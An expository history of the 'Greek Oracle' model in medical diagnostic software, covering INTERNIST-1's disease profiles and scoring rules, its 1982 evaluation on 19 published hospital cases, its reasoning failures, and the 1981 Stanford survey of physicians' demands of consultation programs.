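# The "Greek Oracle" model in medical diagnostic programs and why its makers abandoned it

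## What a "Greek Oracle" program is, and why physicians were offered one

The "Greek Oracle" model is a design for medical diagnostic programs in which the physician types in what she knows about a patient, answers the program's questions, and waits for a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990) named the design in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie were physicians at the University of Pittsburgh, writing about their own group's work. Miller had helped to write INTERNIST-1, a program of this design for general internal medicine (the specialty that treats the diseases of adults without surgery). By 1990 they had spent about five years on its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), in which the physician decides what to ask.

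A year later, Edward Shortliffe, a Stanford physician who had built MYCIN, an early program that advised on serious infections, restated the definition in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991). In his account, the physician turns to the program for advice and answers its questions about the patient, but otherwise defers to "the dialog style and recommendations of the machine". She gives up control of both the conversation and the conclusion. Shortliffe also observed that many programs from the first decade of medical artificial intelligence worked this way, so the label covers much more than INTERNIST-1.

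The opposite design is a steered tool: a program that answers the questions the physician chooses to put and leaves the diagnosis to her.

Both designs work with findings and a differential diagnosis. A finding is one item about a patient, from the history, symptoms, physical examination or laboratory tests. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, call findings "manifestations". Their program recognised about 3,550 of them, and the user had to describe the patient in that fixed vocabulary (for instance, ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT). The differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. A physician who sees a patient with yellow skin starts with a long list and shortens it by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests.

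The knowledge base is the program's store of medical facts, mainly which diseases produce which findings and how often. Its builders keep it separate from the procedures that reason with it. The Pittsburgh group was strict about this. Miller (2010) reports in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that the group took its facts from the published literature and refused to adjust them just to improve the program's results on particular test cases. The separation lets builders later replace the procedures and keep the facts, which is roughly how INTERNIST-1 became QMR.

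A consultation program is meant to advise a physician on a particular patient, as a specialist colleague would. Unlike a textbook, it starts from that patient's findings. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, separates programs for general diagnosis from those for one specialised job, such as interpreting electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). In the slides for a later talk, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) lists only small, specialised programs as being in widespread use. The argument over the Greek Oracle is mostly about the general programs.

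### One patient, seen both ways

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman has painful joints, protein in her urine, and a fever that has lasted three weeks. Her physician suspects lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, but isn't sure.

If she has a Greek Oracle program, she first translates the chart into its vocabulary. She enters the findings that are present, then those she looked for and did not find, and gives the command to proceed. The program controls the rest of the process. It ranks the diseases that fit, asks a question that should help separate the leading candidates, ranks them again using her answer, and repeats this until one disease is far enough ahead or no useful questions remain. Then it displays a diagnosis or, failing that, a ranked list. The procedure makes no use of her own suspicion of lupus. If she thinks the questions are heading in a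 pointless direction, she can only keep answering or stop.

Miller and colleagues published a sample consultation of this kind in 1982, about a woman over 55 with jaundice and fluid in her abdomen. The user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent, then typed GO. From then on, Miller and colleagues wrote, the programs "guide the user through the rest of the diagnostic work-up by asking questions".

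A physician using a steered tool stays in charge of the case. Suppose she already has lupus in mind. She asks which items of the history and physical examination would do most to confirm it, and takes the list back to the bedside. In his history of the project, Miller gives almost exactly this question as one that QMR could answer within seconds. She then asks which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of lupus. An infection of the heart valves might be among them, and she realises that she has not ruled it out, so she orders blood cultures. The program never gives her a diagnosis. In the 2002 slides, Miller calls the clinician in this arrangement the system's "pilot".

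The steered version looks clearly better in this example, partly because the invented physician is good. She already had a sensible disease in mind and thought to ask what else might look like it. If lupus had never occurred to her, she would have asked about something else, and a tool that answers only her questions might never have led her to it. A program that starts from the findings and works through every disease it holds would have had some chance of suggesting lupus. How often physicians are in that position is an empirical question, and the Pittsburgh project was started partly in the belief that they often are.

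### What Jack Myers thought was wrong

Jack Myers chaired the Department of Medicine at Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970. Miller writes that the best clinicians took their hardest cases to him and that he was known as the "Sherlock Holmes" of American diagnosis. He had a photographic memory, and as a young doctor around 1940 he spent 20 hours a week in the library. He often said that in those days one person could master everything medicine had established about internal disease.

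Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that by the end of his time as chairman he had concluded that knowledge in internal medicine had become "vastly too large for any single person to encompass it". He had also observed that busy practitioners often failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly when the disease was unusual, even though they knew the facts that pointed to it.

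These problems call for different help. A physician who lacks a fact needs somewhere to look it up, while one who knows the fact but doesn't think of the disease needs someone to bring it up without being asked. Myers noticed the difference. He thought a computer with its "huge memory" could take care of the missing facts, but he only "wondered" whether it might also help with the overlooked diseases. It isn't obvious that either problem requires a program that conducts the whole case. A searchable reference would help a lot with the facts, and a list of neglected possibilities would help somewhat with the oversights.

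Other people in the field had a motive that fits the Greek Oracle design better. Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist, and Stephen Pauker, a physician, had reviewed the early medical programs in 1978. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, written some fifteen years later, they recall that developers in the early 1970s expected a severe shortage of well-trained physicians and wanted to bring expertise to places that had too little of it. For that reason, they write, developers concentrated on getting the diagnosis right and on matching experienced clinicians. A program that does a specialist's job is more useful to a town without one than a program that helps a specialist think. The shortage did not come, however, and by the time of the later paper people were talking of a "doctor glut". Myers does not mention a shortage in his account. The practitioner he describes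 is competent but overloaded, and does not need replacing.

### How the project began

Myers gave up the chairmanship in 1970 and looked for a research subject. He had once studied blood flow through the abdominal organs, but after almost fifteen years away he felt he had fallen behind the field. He took his two observations to Gerhard Werner, who chaired the Department of Pharmacology and was trying to model part of the nervous system on a computer. Werner's collaborator was Harry Pople, a computer scientist in the university's business school. Pople had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and had also worked closely there with Herbert Simon, who studied how experts solve problems. Werner and Pople were making little progress, and Pople joined Myers's project, although Myers writes that Pople knew nothing about medicine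 and that he himself knew nothing about computer science.

Myers therefore had to show Pople how a diagnosis is made, and he did so using clinicopathological conferences, or CPCs. In a CPC, which is a published hard case, an expert receives the patient's history, examination and test results and reasons towards a diagnosis in front of an audience before the pathologist reveals the answer. Myers chose CPCs because they contained plenty of clinical detail and the correct diagnosis was known. He went through dozens of them, explaining at each small step what the information meant to him and why he was considering one disease rather than another. Miller identifies the method as protocol analysis, Simon's technique of having an expert think aloud while someone else studies the steps. Myers said it felt like psychoanalysis. Pople then wrote programs to imitate what he had heard, and people jokingly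 called the project "Jack in the box".

Those sessions may have done a lot to determine the program's design, though this is an inference that Myers does not draw himself. Pople was listening to a famous consultant work on cases that arrived complete, in a format that ends with the expert committing himself to a diagnosis, rather than watching a practitioner look things up between appointments. A program that imitates this will naturally take in a case and give back a diagnosis. The goals for INTERNIST-1 in Miller's slides are similar. The program was to take in the patient's history, examination and laboratory data, produce either concluded diagnoses or a differential diagnosis, and be able to "lead" the physician through an economical series of further questions and tests.

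The first version did not work. It contained a great deal of anatomy and physiology that Myers had explained to Pople, and it ran slowly and got caught in loops. Myers dates the basic structure of its simpler replacement to 1972. But Miller, who joined in March 1973 as a second-year medical student who could already program, remembers arriving just as Myers and Pople were abandoning the first approach. He describes his role as knowing just enough of each subject to explain Myers and Pople to each other.

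The group first called its program DIALOG, for diagnostic logic, but received letters from lawyers because Lockheed, the aerospace company, already had a system of that name. The group renamed it INTERNIST. The American Society for Internal Medicine, which published a journal called *The Internist*, objected, so the group added a numeral.

### A label applied afterwards

In 1982 INTERNIST-1's makers presented it as one of many computer-based tools for extending what a physician can do, not as an oracle. They called it "experimental" and a "consultant" in the title of their paper, and wrote that for the present it "remains a research tool". After trying it on 19 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they concluded that it was not reliable enough for use on patients. Before anyone used it that way, they wanted a prospective clinical trial to compare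 its accuracy, cost and danger to the patient with those of clinicians.

Few physicians could have used INTERNIST-1 even if they had wanted to. According to Miller, running a case required an account on a research computer at Stanford, and getting an account required federal grant support. For the profession, INTERNIST-1 was mostly a demonstration of what a diagnostic consultant might one day be.

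The 1990 label also simplifies the program a little, because INTERNIST-1 did not always give a diagnosis. When it ran out of questions and no disease was far enough ahead of the others, it listed the remaining candidates in order and explained that it could not resolve them, leaving the physician to make the diagnosis. But the label fits well in one respect, since the program had chosen the questions up to that point.

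Between 1982 and 1990, the makers changed their view of what had gone wrong. The errors that Miller and colleagues classified after the 19 cases were all errors of fact or reasoning, such as gaps in the knowledge base, an inability to account for the order in which symptoms had appeared, and findings attributed to the wrong disease. The classification did not cover who should run the consultation. In Miller's 2002 slides, the first lesson learned from INTERNIST-1 is that the "Greek Oracle" model was flawed.

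## INTERNIST-1: how the program reached a diagnosis, and how it fared on 19 cases

We need to know how INTERNIST-1 handled a case to judge whether its trouble lay in its reasoning or in who ran the consultation. A fairly short set of procedures scored the diseases, chose the questions and decided when to stop, using facts from the knowledge base.

### The disease profiles

By 1982 the knowledge base contained more than 500 disease profiles, which draw on about 3,550 findings. Each profile lists the findings that physicians have reported in patients with one disease, including age, sex and predisposing factors. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, has about 75 entries, starting with age bands and ending with what a pathologist sees in a liver sample. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and that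 its profiles covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

In the 1970s, developers of expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) usually got their facts by interviewing a specialist. Myers's memory would have made him an ideal subject, but he decided to rely on published research instead. According to Miller, a finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups had reported it, each from its own patients.

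Volunteers, typically senior medical students, residents or faculty members, did much of the work. A volunteer picked a disease that had no profile yet, read the textbooks for an overview, and then worked through 50 to 250 journal articles, which took two to four weeks full-time. The draft had 85 findings on average, though some had 25 and others 250. Experts helped settle inconsistencies, and a seminar under Myers compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases to see what was missing. Myers then tested it by entering a blatantly typical case of the disease, followed by harder cases from journals and local practice. When the program missed one, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to find out whether a gap in the facts was the cause.

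Miller gives a practical reason for storing findings and leaving treatments out. The signs produced by an untreated disease change slowly, and a typical profile needed revision at a rate of only 1 to 3 per cent a year. The best drug for the same disease may change within a few years, and keeping treatments up to date would have taken far more work.

A later experiment gives some reason to trust the method. In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse, a physician who had joined the project, and her colleagues asked clinical experts at seven distant sites to write a profile of perinephric abscess, a pocket of infection around the kidney. Miller reports that the profiles were remarkably similar. But the experts all started from the same 109 articles and used software that enforced consistency, so the experiment did not test whether they would have picked the same articles.

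Each entry in a profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a physician who sees the finding should consider the disease as its explanation. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is an estimate of how often patients with the disease have the finding. For example, fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients with the disease have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because fever is too common to point to any particular disease.

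Each finding also has a third number, its import, which is the same for every disease. It runs from 1 to 5 and measures how important it is to explain the finding in any patient who has it. A physician can usually ignore a finding of import 1, but her final diagnoses must explain a finding of import 5.

These numbers were less exact than they look. Miller and colleagues called them "shorthand for judgmental information" because the medical literature mostly offered no true quantities. Myers and other senior clinicians assigned the evoking strengths from experience, which became easier once about half the diseases had been entered and they could compare the values already given to other causes of the same finding. Miller described the frequencies as firmly based on the literature, since contributors worked from how many of the reported patients had each finding. But Pople, in *Heuristic Methods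 for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982), called the frequencies largely subjective too, because published reports varied widely.

The knowledge base also held about 2,600 links between diagnoses, each recording that one disease causes another, precedes it or makes it more likely. About 6,500 other relations connected findings with one another. If the physician entered scanty menstrual periods, for example, the program could infer that the patient was female.

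### From findings to a score

For every finding that the physician entered as present, the program looked up all the diseases whose profiles contained it and put them on a master list. Any disease that could explain even one finding was therefore a candidate at the start. For each candidate the program then kept four lists:

- findings in the patient that the disease explains
- findings that the disease can produce but the patient does not have
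- findings in the patient that the disease does not explain
- findings in the profile about which the physician has said nothing yet

The first three lists determined the score, and the fourth was a stock of possible questions. To score a disease, the program converted each rating into points:

| Rating | Evoking strength: points for a disease that explains a finding | Frequency: points against a disease when the patient lacks a finding | Import: points against a disease that leaves a finding unexplained |
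|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finding too common to suggest a disease: +1 | | |
| 1 | Disease is a rare or unusual cause: +4 | Rare in the disease: −1 | Usually unimportant: −2 |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances: +10 | In a substantial minority of cases: −4 | Can often be ignored, depending on context: −6 |
| 3 | Disease is the commonest cause, though not overwhelmingly: +20 | In about half of cases: −7 | Medium importance: −10 |
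| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause: +40 | In a substantial majority of cases: −15 | Rarely possible to disregard: −20 |
| 5 | Finding occurs only in this disease: +80 | In essentially all cases: −30 | A final diagnosis must explain it: −40 |

The score of a disease was the sum of these points, plus a bonus if the program had already concluded a related disease.

Suppose that a patient has been drinking recently, is jaundiced, has lost his appetite and has a moderately enlarged liver. His SGOT, an enzyme that injured liver cells release into the blood, is between 120 and 400. A liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells. He has no fever, and he has one other finding, of import 4, that does not occur in the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. Leaving out his age and sex, the score for alcoholic hepatitis works out as follows:

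| Item | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recent alcohol intake | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Moderately enlarged liver | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| SGOT 120 to 400 | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Loss of appetite | evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Mallory bodies in the biopsy | evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Fever, absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| The unexplained finding | import 4 | −20 |
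| Total | | 14 |

The six findings in favour add 49 points, and the other two subtract 35. Before the biopsy, the same patient would have scored −6.

The bonus for related diseases, 20 points times the link's frequency in the knowledge base, could be larger than anything in this example. If the program had concluded alcoholic hepatitis, it would have added 60 points to the score of micronodal cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that often follows, before counting any of the patient's findings. A finding for which cirrhosis is the overwhelming cause would have added only 40.

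Pople explains that scores double in the upper part of the scale because the designers meant two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to count as much as one with a strength of 5, two of strength 3 as much as one of strength 4, and so on. Probabilities don't combine this way, and nobody on the project claimed they did. Minor findings can add up as a result. Five findings for which a disease is only an unusual cause give it 20 points, as many as one finding for which it is the most common cause. Pople noticed that a large volume of unimportant data sometimes drew the program away from a few important and specific facts.

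### Competitors and the 90-point rule

After scoring the diseases, the program sorted the master list and temporarily set aside those too far below the top one. Some of the remaining diseases were rival explanations of the same findings, and others might be present at the same time. A patient can have both gout and pneumonia, for example, so ruling out one does not help confirm the other.

Myers and Pople had first hoped to separate competing diagnoses with a fixed classification, which placed viral hepatitis, for example, under infections of the liver cells, and those infections under diseases of the liver. This failed because a disease can belong in several places. Infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) affects both the liver and the lymph nodes, but the classification allowed it only one place.

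The replacement was a rule that used only the patient's findings. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

Suppose a patient has jaundice, an enlarged liver and painful joints. Disease A explains the jaundice and the enlarged liver, leaving only the joint pain unexplained. Disease B explains only the jaundice, leaving the enlarged liver and the joint pain. The findings A leaves unexplained are a subset of those B leaves, so adding B to A explains nothing further, and the two compete. Disease C explains only the joint pain, leaving the jaundice and the enlarged liver. Neither A's unexplained findings nor C's contain the other's, so the program would allow that A and C were both present.

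The leading diagnosis and its competitors formed what Miller and colleagues called a problem area, the differential diagnosis the program worked on. The program built this list afresh from each case's findings, so it did not always look like one a clinician would draw up.

Pople thought this was the hard part of diagnosis and that other programs had left it out. Most of them required the physician to list the possible diseases and then helped choose among them. But a physician who already has the right list, he argued, seldom needs a consultant. The one who needs help can't tell which findings belong together, or whether the patient has one disease or two. Pople also cited studies in which people clung to their first formulation of a problem, sometimes against overwhelming evidence. This is a good argument for letting the program organise the case, since a physician who has misconceived the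 problem is likely to ask the wrong questions if the program only answers what it is asked.

If the leading diagnosis had no competitors, the program concluded it immediately. Otherwise, the leader had to be at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. The designers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease, so one such finding was not enough by itself to reach a conclusion.

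The diagnosis depended on a disease's lead over its nearest competitor, not on its absolute score. The patient with 14 points for alcoholic hepatitis would get that diagnosis if the nearest competitor had −80, but not if it had 0. This let the program diagnose by elimination, as physicians do, without a decisive test that might be dangerous or unavailable. But if the true disease was missing from the list, the program could diagnose the leading candidate simply because the others scored poorly.

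Pople cites a small outside test of the rule. In a 1981 MIT thesis, Sherman compared two procedures for diagnosing birth defects on the same 35 cases. The first, modelled on INTERNIST-1, required a lead over the runner-up, and the second, modelled on a program called PIP, required a fixed score. The first procedure concluded the correct syndrome in 34 cases and reached no conclusion in the other. The second concluded the correct syndrome in 30 cases, reached no conclusion in four, and concluded a wrong syndrome in two, including one where it also concluded the correct one. The differences in wrong and missing conclusions were not statistically significant, and birth defects are a much narrower field than internal medicine.

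When the lead was too small, the program asked questions, in one of three modes:

- If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it used the pursuing mode. It asked about findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, since a few positive answers might carry the leader past 90.
- If two to four diseases lay within 45 points of the leader, it used the discriminating mode and asked whatever would most widen the gap between their scores.
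- If five or more lay within 45 points, it used the ruling-out mode. It asked about findings that are nearly always present in the contenders, expecting that several negative answers would remove some of them.

The program asked its questions in small groups, starting with the useful items of history, then the physical examination, then laboratory tests in order of cost and danger. After each group it scored all the diseases again and rebuilt the problem area, which might now have a different leading disease. Pople writes that this caution about tests was partly necessary because the program often began with the wrong problem, and a bolder strategy might have called for an expensive test to pursue it.

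### What happened after GO

Miller and colleagues' sample consultation, case 30-1969, concerns the woman with jaundice and fluid in her abdomen. The printed transcript is abridged, but it shows how the user and the program divided the work. The user entered the 65 findings and typed GO. The program itself then chose which findings to disregard for the moment, which to consider, and what question to work on, and it displayed these choices. It considered two dozen findings, mostly signs of liver disease, and set out to determine whether she had chronic active hepatitis, a lasting inflammation of the liver, or primary biliary cirrhosis, which destroys the small bile ducts.

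The program then prompted the user for findings on the fats in her blood. High cholesterol would have favoured biliary cirrhosis, and low cholesterol would have favoured hepatitis, but the published case gave no value, so the user typed N/A ("not available"). The user then answered no to questions about fatty deposits in the skin and about abnormal red blood cells called target cells.

The program then asked two questions about urea in the blood, a measure of how well the kidneys work. It did so because it was about to ask for the level of urobilinogen, a product of bile, in the urine, and that measurement can mislead when the kidneys are failing. The patient's urea was not high, but no urobilinogen value was available. The program concluded that the patient had chronic active hepatitis.

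The user answered no to four of the six specific questions and N/A to the other two. Miller and colleagues comment that the program had probably almost reached its diagnosis before it asked anything. So although the program conducted the questioning, the diagnosis in this case depended mainly on the user's list of findings. The user had to decide what in the chart was worth entering and how to express it in the program's vocabulary, and had no comparable influence afterwards. The program sometimes invited the user to enter any findings of a certain type, such as those from inspecting the skin, but otherwise the user could only answer yes, no or N/A.

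After diagnosing hepatitis, the program removed the findings that hepatitis explained and started again with the rest. It now used several findings that it had disregarded in the first round. It concluded that the abdominal fluid was a transudate, a watery fluid that pressure forces out of the blood vessels. This conclusion scored higher because the condition is linked to hepatitis.

The program then pursued hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. The evidence included a flapping tremor of the hands and a high level of ammonia in the blood, which the program had twice set aside. The link from hepatitis gave this diagnosis a bonus as well. The program asked whether anyone had taken a sample of spinal fluid, which could have provided a glutamine value, but no one had. No useful questions remained. In that situation the program relaxed its criteria and accepted a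 diagnosis that was already close, so it concluded hepatic encephalopathy without the usual margin.

The user stopped the analysis at this point because the program had covered the major diagnoses. Otherwise it would have tried to explain the arthritis and the pleurisy (inflammation around the lungs). It normally stopped only when every unexplained finding had an import of 2 or less. If it ran out of questions while several competing diagnoses were still close together, it deferred the decision on that group of findings and took up another problem. Pople reports that solving the second problem often helped with the first.

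Once the program had concluded a diagnosis, by contrast, it could not withdraw it, even when later answers contradicted it. The findings that the diagnosis had explained no longer counted towards any other disease, so an early mistake could remove the evidence for the right diagnosis.

A second case, which Pople chose to show the program's habits, went less smoothly at first. The patient had a severe illness with fever, which the hospital's doctors had correctly diagnosed as leptospirosis, an infection people catch from animals. Pople did not consider the case especially difficult. The initial findings pointed to the liver, the kidneys and the body as a whole, and the patient had recently been in contact with small wild animals. Pople thought most experienced physicians would have connected these facts from the outset, but the program began by working on one part of the illness at a time.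 He writes that in complex cases it often started with wholly inappropriate problems and could spend an inordinate time on them. This seldom led to a false conclusion, but it lengthened sessions that, by Miller's later estimate, typically took 60 to 90 minutes.

It also shows that the program shared a weakness with the physicians it was supposed to help. Pople had worried about people who hold on to their first idea of a problem. INTERNIST-1 readily changed its focus when the scores changed, which usually let it recover from a wrong start, but it could not check whether it was working on the right problem, and nothing in its logic guaranteed that it would reach the right one. The group had known for years about the drawback of working on one problem at a time. In 1977, in *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving*, Pople reported that the method gave a correct diagnosis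 in the great majority of cases tested, but wrote that the search could be much better if the program could consider all the problems, and the relations between them, at once.

### Nineteen published cases

The 1982 evaluation used cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital's clinicopathological conferences, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published regularly since 1924. According to Mass General's *History of the MGH Case Records*, the guest physicians who reason through these cases are often, but not always, right.

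Miller and colleagues chose cases from 1969 because the group had never run a case from that year through the program, and they left the knowledge base unchanged throughout. The program got only the findings that the guest physician, or discussant, had been given. They compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and of the hospital clinicians who had looked after the patients.

The evaluators examined 42 cases and accepted 19. A case qualified only if the knowledge base contained all its major diagnoses, meaning those central to the patient's problem. They thought this fair because the program could not diagnose a disease missing from its knowledge base. They had also expected to exclude about this many cases. If the knowledge base contains three-quarters of all major diagnoses and a case has three of them, the chance that all three are included is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42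 per cent.

The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. A diagnosis was definitive if the physician or program stated it outright, and tentative if it came first on an unresolved list. A correct disease listed second did not count.

| Major diagnoses in the 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
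| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

When both kinds of correct answer are counted, the program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 per cent). The hospital's own clinicians found 28 (65 per cent), and the invited expert discussants found 35 (81 per cent).

INTERNIST-1 was no more prone to false diagnoses than the clinicians or the discussants. It named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, against 13 each for the other two groups. Its definitive diagnoses were right about as often as theirs, 17 times out of 22, compared with 23 out of 31 for the clinicians and 29 out of 40 for the discussants. In four of the five cases where its definitive diagnosis was wrong, the discussant had also gone wrong. The program fell short by missing 18 diagnoses, though the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of these. On seven occasions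 it was right where the clinicians or the discussant had failed.

This was remarkable for a program that added up points from a table, as Miller and colleagues said. But the design favoured it in several ways, most importantly in the selection of cases. Each of the 23 rejected cases had at least one major diagnosis that the program could not have made, so including them would have added at least 23 misses to its 18. The physicians would have missed some diagnoses in those cases too, but not because they didn't know of the disease. In practice, a physician can't check in advance whether a patient has one of the 500 diseases on file.

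The project members also read the final diagnoses to select the cases before entering any of them. Miller and colleagues describe no blinding, so the people who translated each chart into the program's vocabulary may have known the diagnosis while deciding which findings to enter. This could have helped the program, since its result in the sample consultation depended heavily on the user's list of findings.

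The use of published cases also limited what the evaluation could show about the Greek Oracle design. When the program asked for a test that the hospital had not done or the journal had not printed, the answer could only be N/A. The evaluation therefore measured the program's conclusions from a fixed set of facts and could not show whether its questions would have led a physician to the right examinations sooner. No physician in the study used the program, so the evaluation also did not measure whether its advice would have improved a physician's diagnosis. Miller and colleagues made a similar point, writing that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use.

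### Where the reasoning failed

The most common failure, which occurred six times, was that the program gave a finding the wrong explanation. In case 17-1969, the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and low blood potassium. The disease profiles included both factors that lead to a disease and findings that the disease produces, and the program's procedures could not distinguish between them. Low potassium was in the profile of hepatic encephalopathy as a predisposing factor, because it helps bring on the condition. When the program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, it marked the low potassium as explained and never searched for its cause.

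Pople describes a related error. High pressure in the veins around the liver can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has first produced swollen veins in the gullet. The profile listed both the swollen veins and the vomiting, but did not record that the second depends on the first. So the program could attribute bleeding to the liver in a patient whose gullet was normal, and then stop looking for an ulcer.

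The program also double-counted findings that tend to occur together. Patients with a certain form of bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in the blood usually have it in the urine too, so the second finding adds little to the first, but each was worth 10 points for alcoholic hepatitis. This made the program favour the most common explanation too strongly.

The program could represent time only through a few words in its vocabulary. Miller illustrates this with appendicitis, in which pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. The lists of findings for these two patients would differ only in that one would include acute abdominal pain and the other chronic.

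The program could not reason about anatomy either. In case 23-1969, it could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a mass in the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it concluded liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis. Two more failures occurred because it did not recognise how severe a problem was, once with a low potassium level and once with inflammation of the blood vessels throughout the body.

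Finally, the program could not consider a complicated case as a whole, a limitation Miller and colleagues described as "tunnel vision". It compared the diseases within one problem area and could use the links between diseases only after settling on one of them, which might already be the wrong choice.

Some errors came from omissions or incorrect ratings in the profiles, which a few days of library research could have fixed. Fixing most of the others required changing how the profiles were structured. Miller and colleagues wanted to add intermediate states between findings and diseases, so that a disease could explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state between them. For example, vomited blood would count towards liver disease only if there was evidence of the swollen veins that link the two. They did not think the program would be reliable enough to use on patients until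 someone had made and tested this change.

The remedy brought back an old problem. The group's first program had reasoned from detailed chains of causes, and its search had become unmanageable. Pople argued that a program needs this detail to check its explanations, but that too much of it can keep the program from finding that one disease accounts for everything. He hoped that the successor, CADUCEUS, would avoid the problem by combining the chains of causes with several overlapping classifications of disease. The labour this required was one reason the project later split.

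Pople also wanted to change how physicians interacted with the program. Physicians who had used INTERNIST-1 on real clinical problems had told him they needed to know why it interpreted a case as it did and what prompted its questions. They also needed reassurance that it had considered other interpretations, "most notably" the physician's own. INTERNIST-1 accepted only findings, so a physician could not enter a diagnosis. Pople proposed that CADUCEUS let physicians state their own view of a case and ask the program to criticise it.

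## What physicians said they wanted: the Stanford survey published in 1981

Pople's evidence about what physicians wanted came from the few who had tried INTERNIST-1 on real problems. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) studied the question more formally in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. They gave a questionnaire to 146 physicians in and around Stanford to learn what doctors would demand of a consultation program before using it.

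*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by the developers of MYCIN, describes how Shortliffe's group firmly believed through the 1970s that a program had to explain its advice. They thought physicians had rejected the earlier statistical programs largely because those programs gave no explanations. But they had no proof, which would have required a controlled study of a working program in a clinic. A survey was more practical, and it became possible in 1980, when Stanford hosted the annual workshop on artificial intelligence in medicine, the Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation provided money, and Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology who knew statistics and study design, joined the project.

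### Who answered, and how to read the scores

The group attached a two-day course for physicians to the workshop and mailed the questionnaire to everyone who registered. Eighty-five physicians, 90 per cent of those registered, returned it. Physicians who sign up for a course on medical computing are unlikely to be typical, so Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 physicians picked at random, 57 from the Stanford medical faculty and 92 affiliated doctors from the surrounding community. The letter also invited them to the course, but none registered. After a reminder, 61 of the 149 (41 per cent) filled in the questionnaire.

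The questionnaire had three scales. The Acceptance scale covered eight real and imagined uses of computers, from computerised medical records to computers that would replace doctors in places with too few of them. On average the physicians accepted 5.5 of the eight, and more than 80 per cent supported the five major ones.

The Expectation scale had 17 statements about how consultation programs would affect medical practice. Nearly all described effects a physician might dread, such as "Will dehumanize medical practice". The Demand scale had 15 statements about what a program should be able to do. Physicians responded to each statement with one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe converted these to numbers from −2 to +2.

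A positive score on the Demand scale means that physicians thought the capability important, but on the Expectation scale it means that they thought the harm unlikely. For instance, the statement that programs would reduce the need for specialists scored +0.99 on the Expectation scale, so on the whole physicians did not believe it.

### Fears and demands

The physicians were fairly calm about the programs' likely effects. They averaged +0.42 on the 17 Expectation statements. The only three statements that scored below zero were that programs would increase government control of physicians' practices (−0.26), that patients would blame the program for errors (−0.23), and that care would cost more (−0.14). The physicians did not expect programs to force them to think like a computer (+0.73) or to lower them in their patients' eyes (+0.45).

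The physicians thought wasted time was the least likely harm from the programs (+1.05). Presumably most of them were imagining something quicker than INTERNIST-1, whose sessions typically took more than an hour, or MYCIN, whose sessions could take 30 minutes to an hour.

Physicians disagreed about some statements in ways the averages don't show. The statement that programs would threaten personal and professional privacy scored +0.02, close to neutral, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers were spread, was 1.41. That is what you would get if equal numbers of physicians had ticked each of the five boxes.

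Later writers used the Demand ratings more than any other part of the study. The right-hand column gives the answers of 29 non-physicians on the course who worked in medical research or medical computing.

| A consultation program should … | Physicians | Non-physicians |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| be portable, so that physicians can use it any time and anywhere | 1.14 | 1.52 |
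| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| learn automatically from its dealings with medical experts | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| show common sense | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.19 |
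| respond to the voice, without typing | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | −0.22 |
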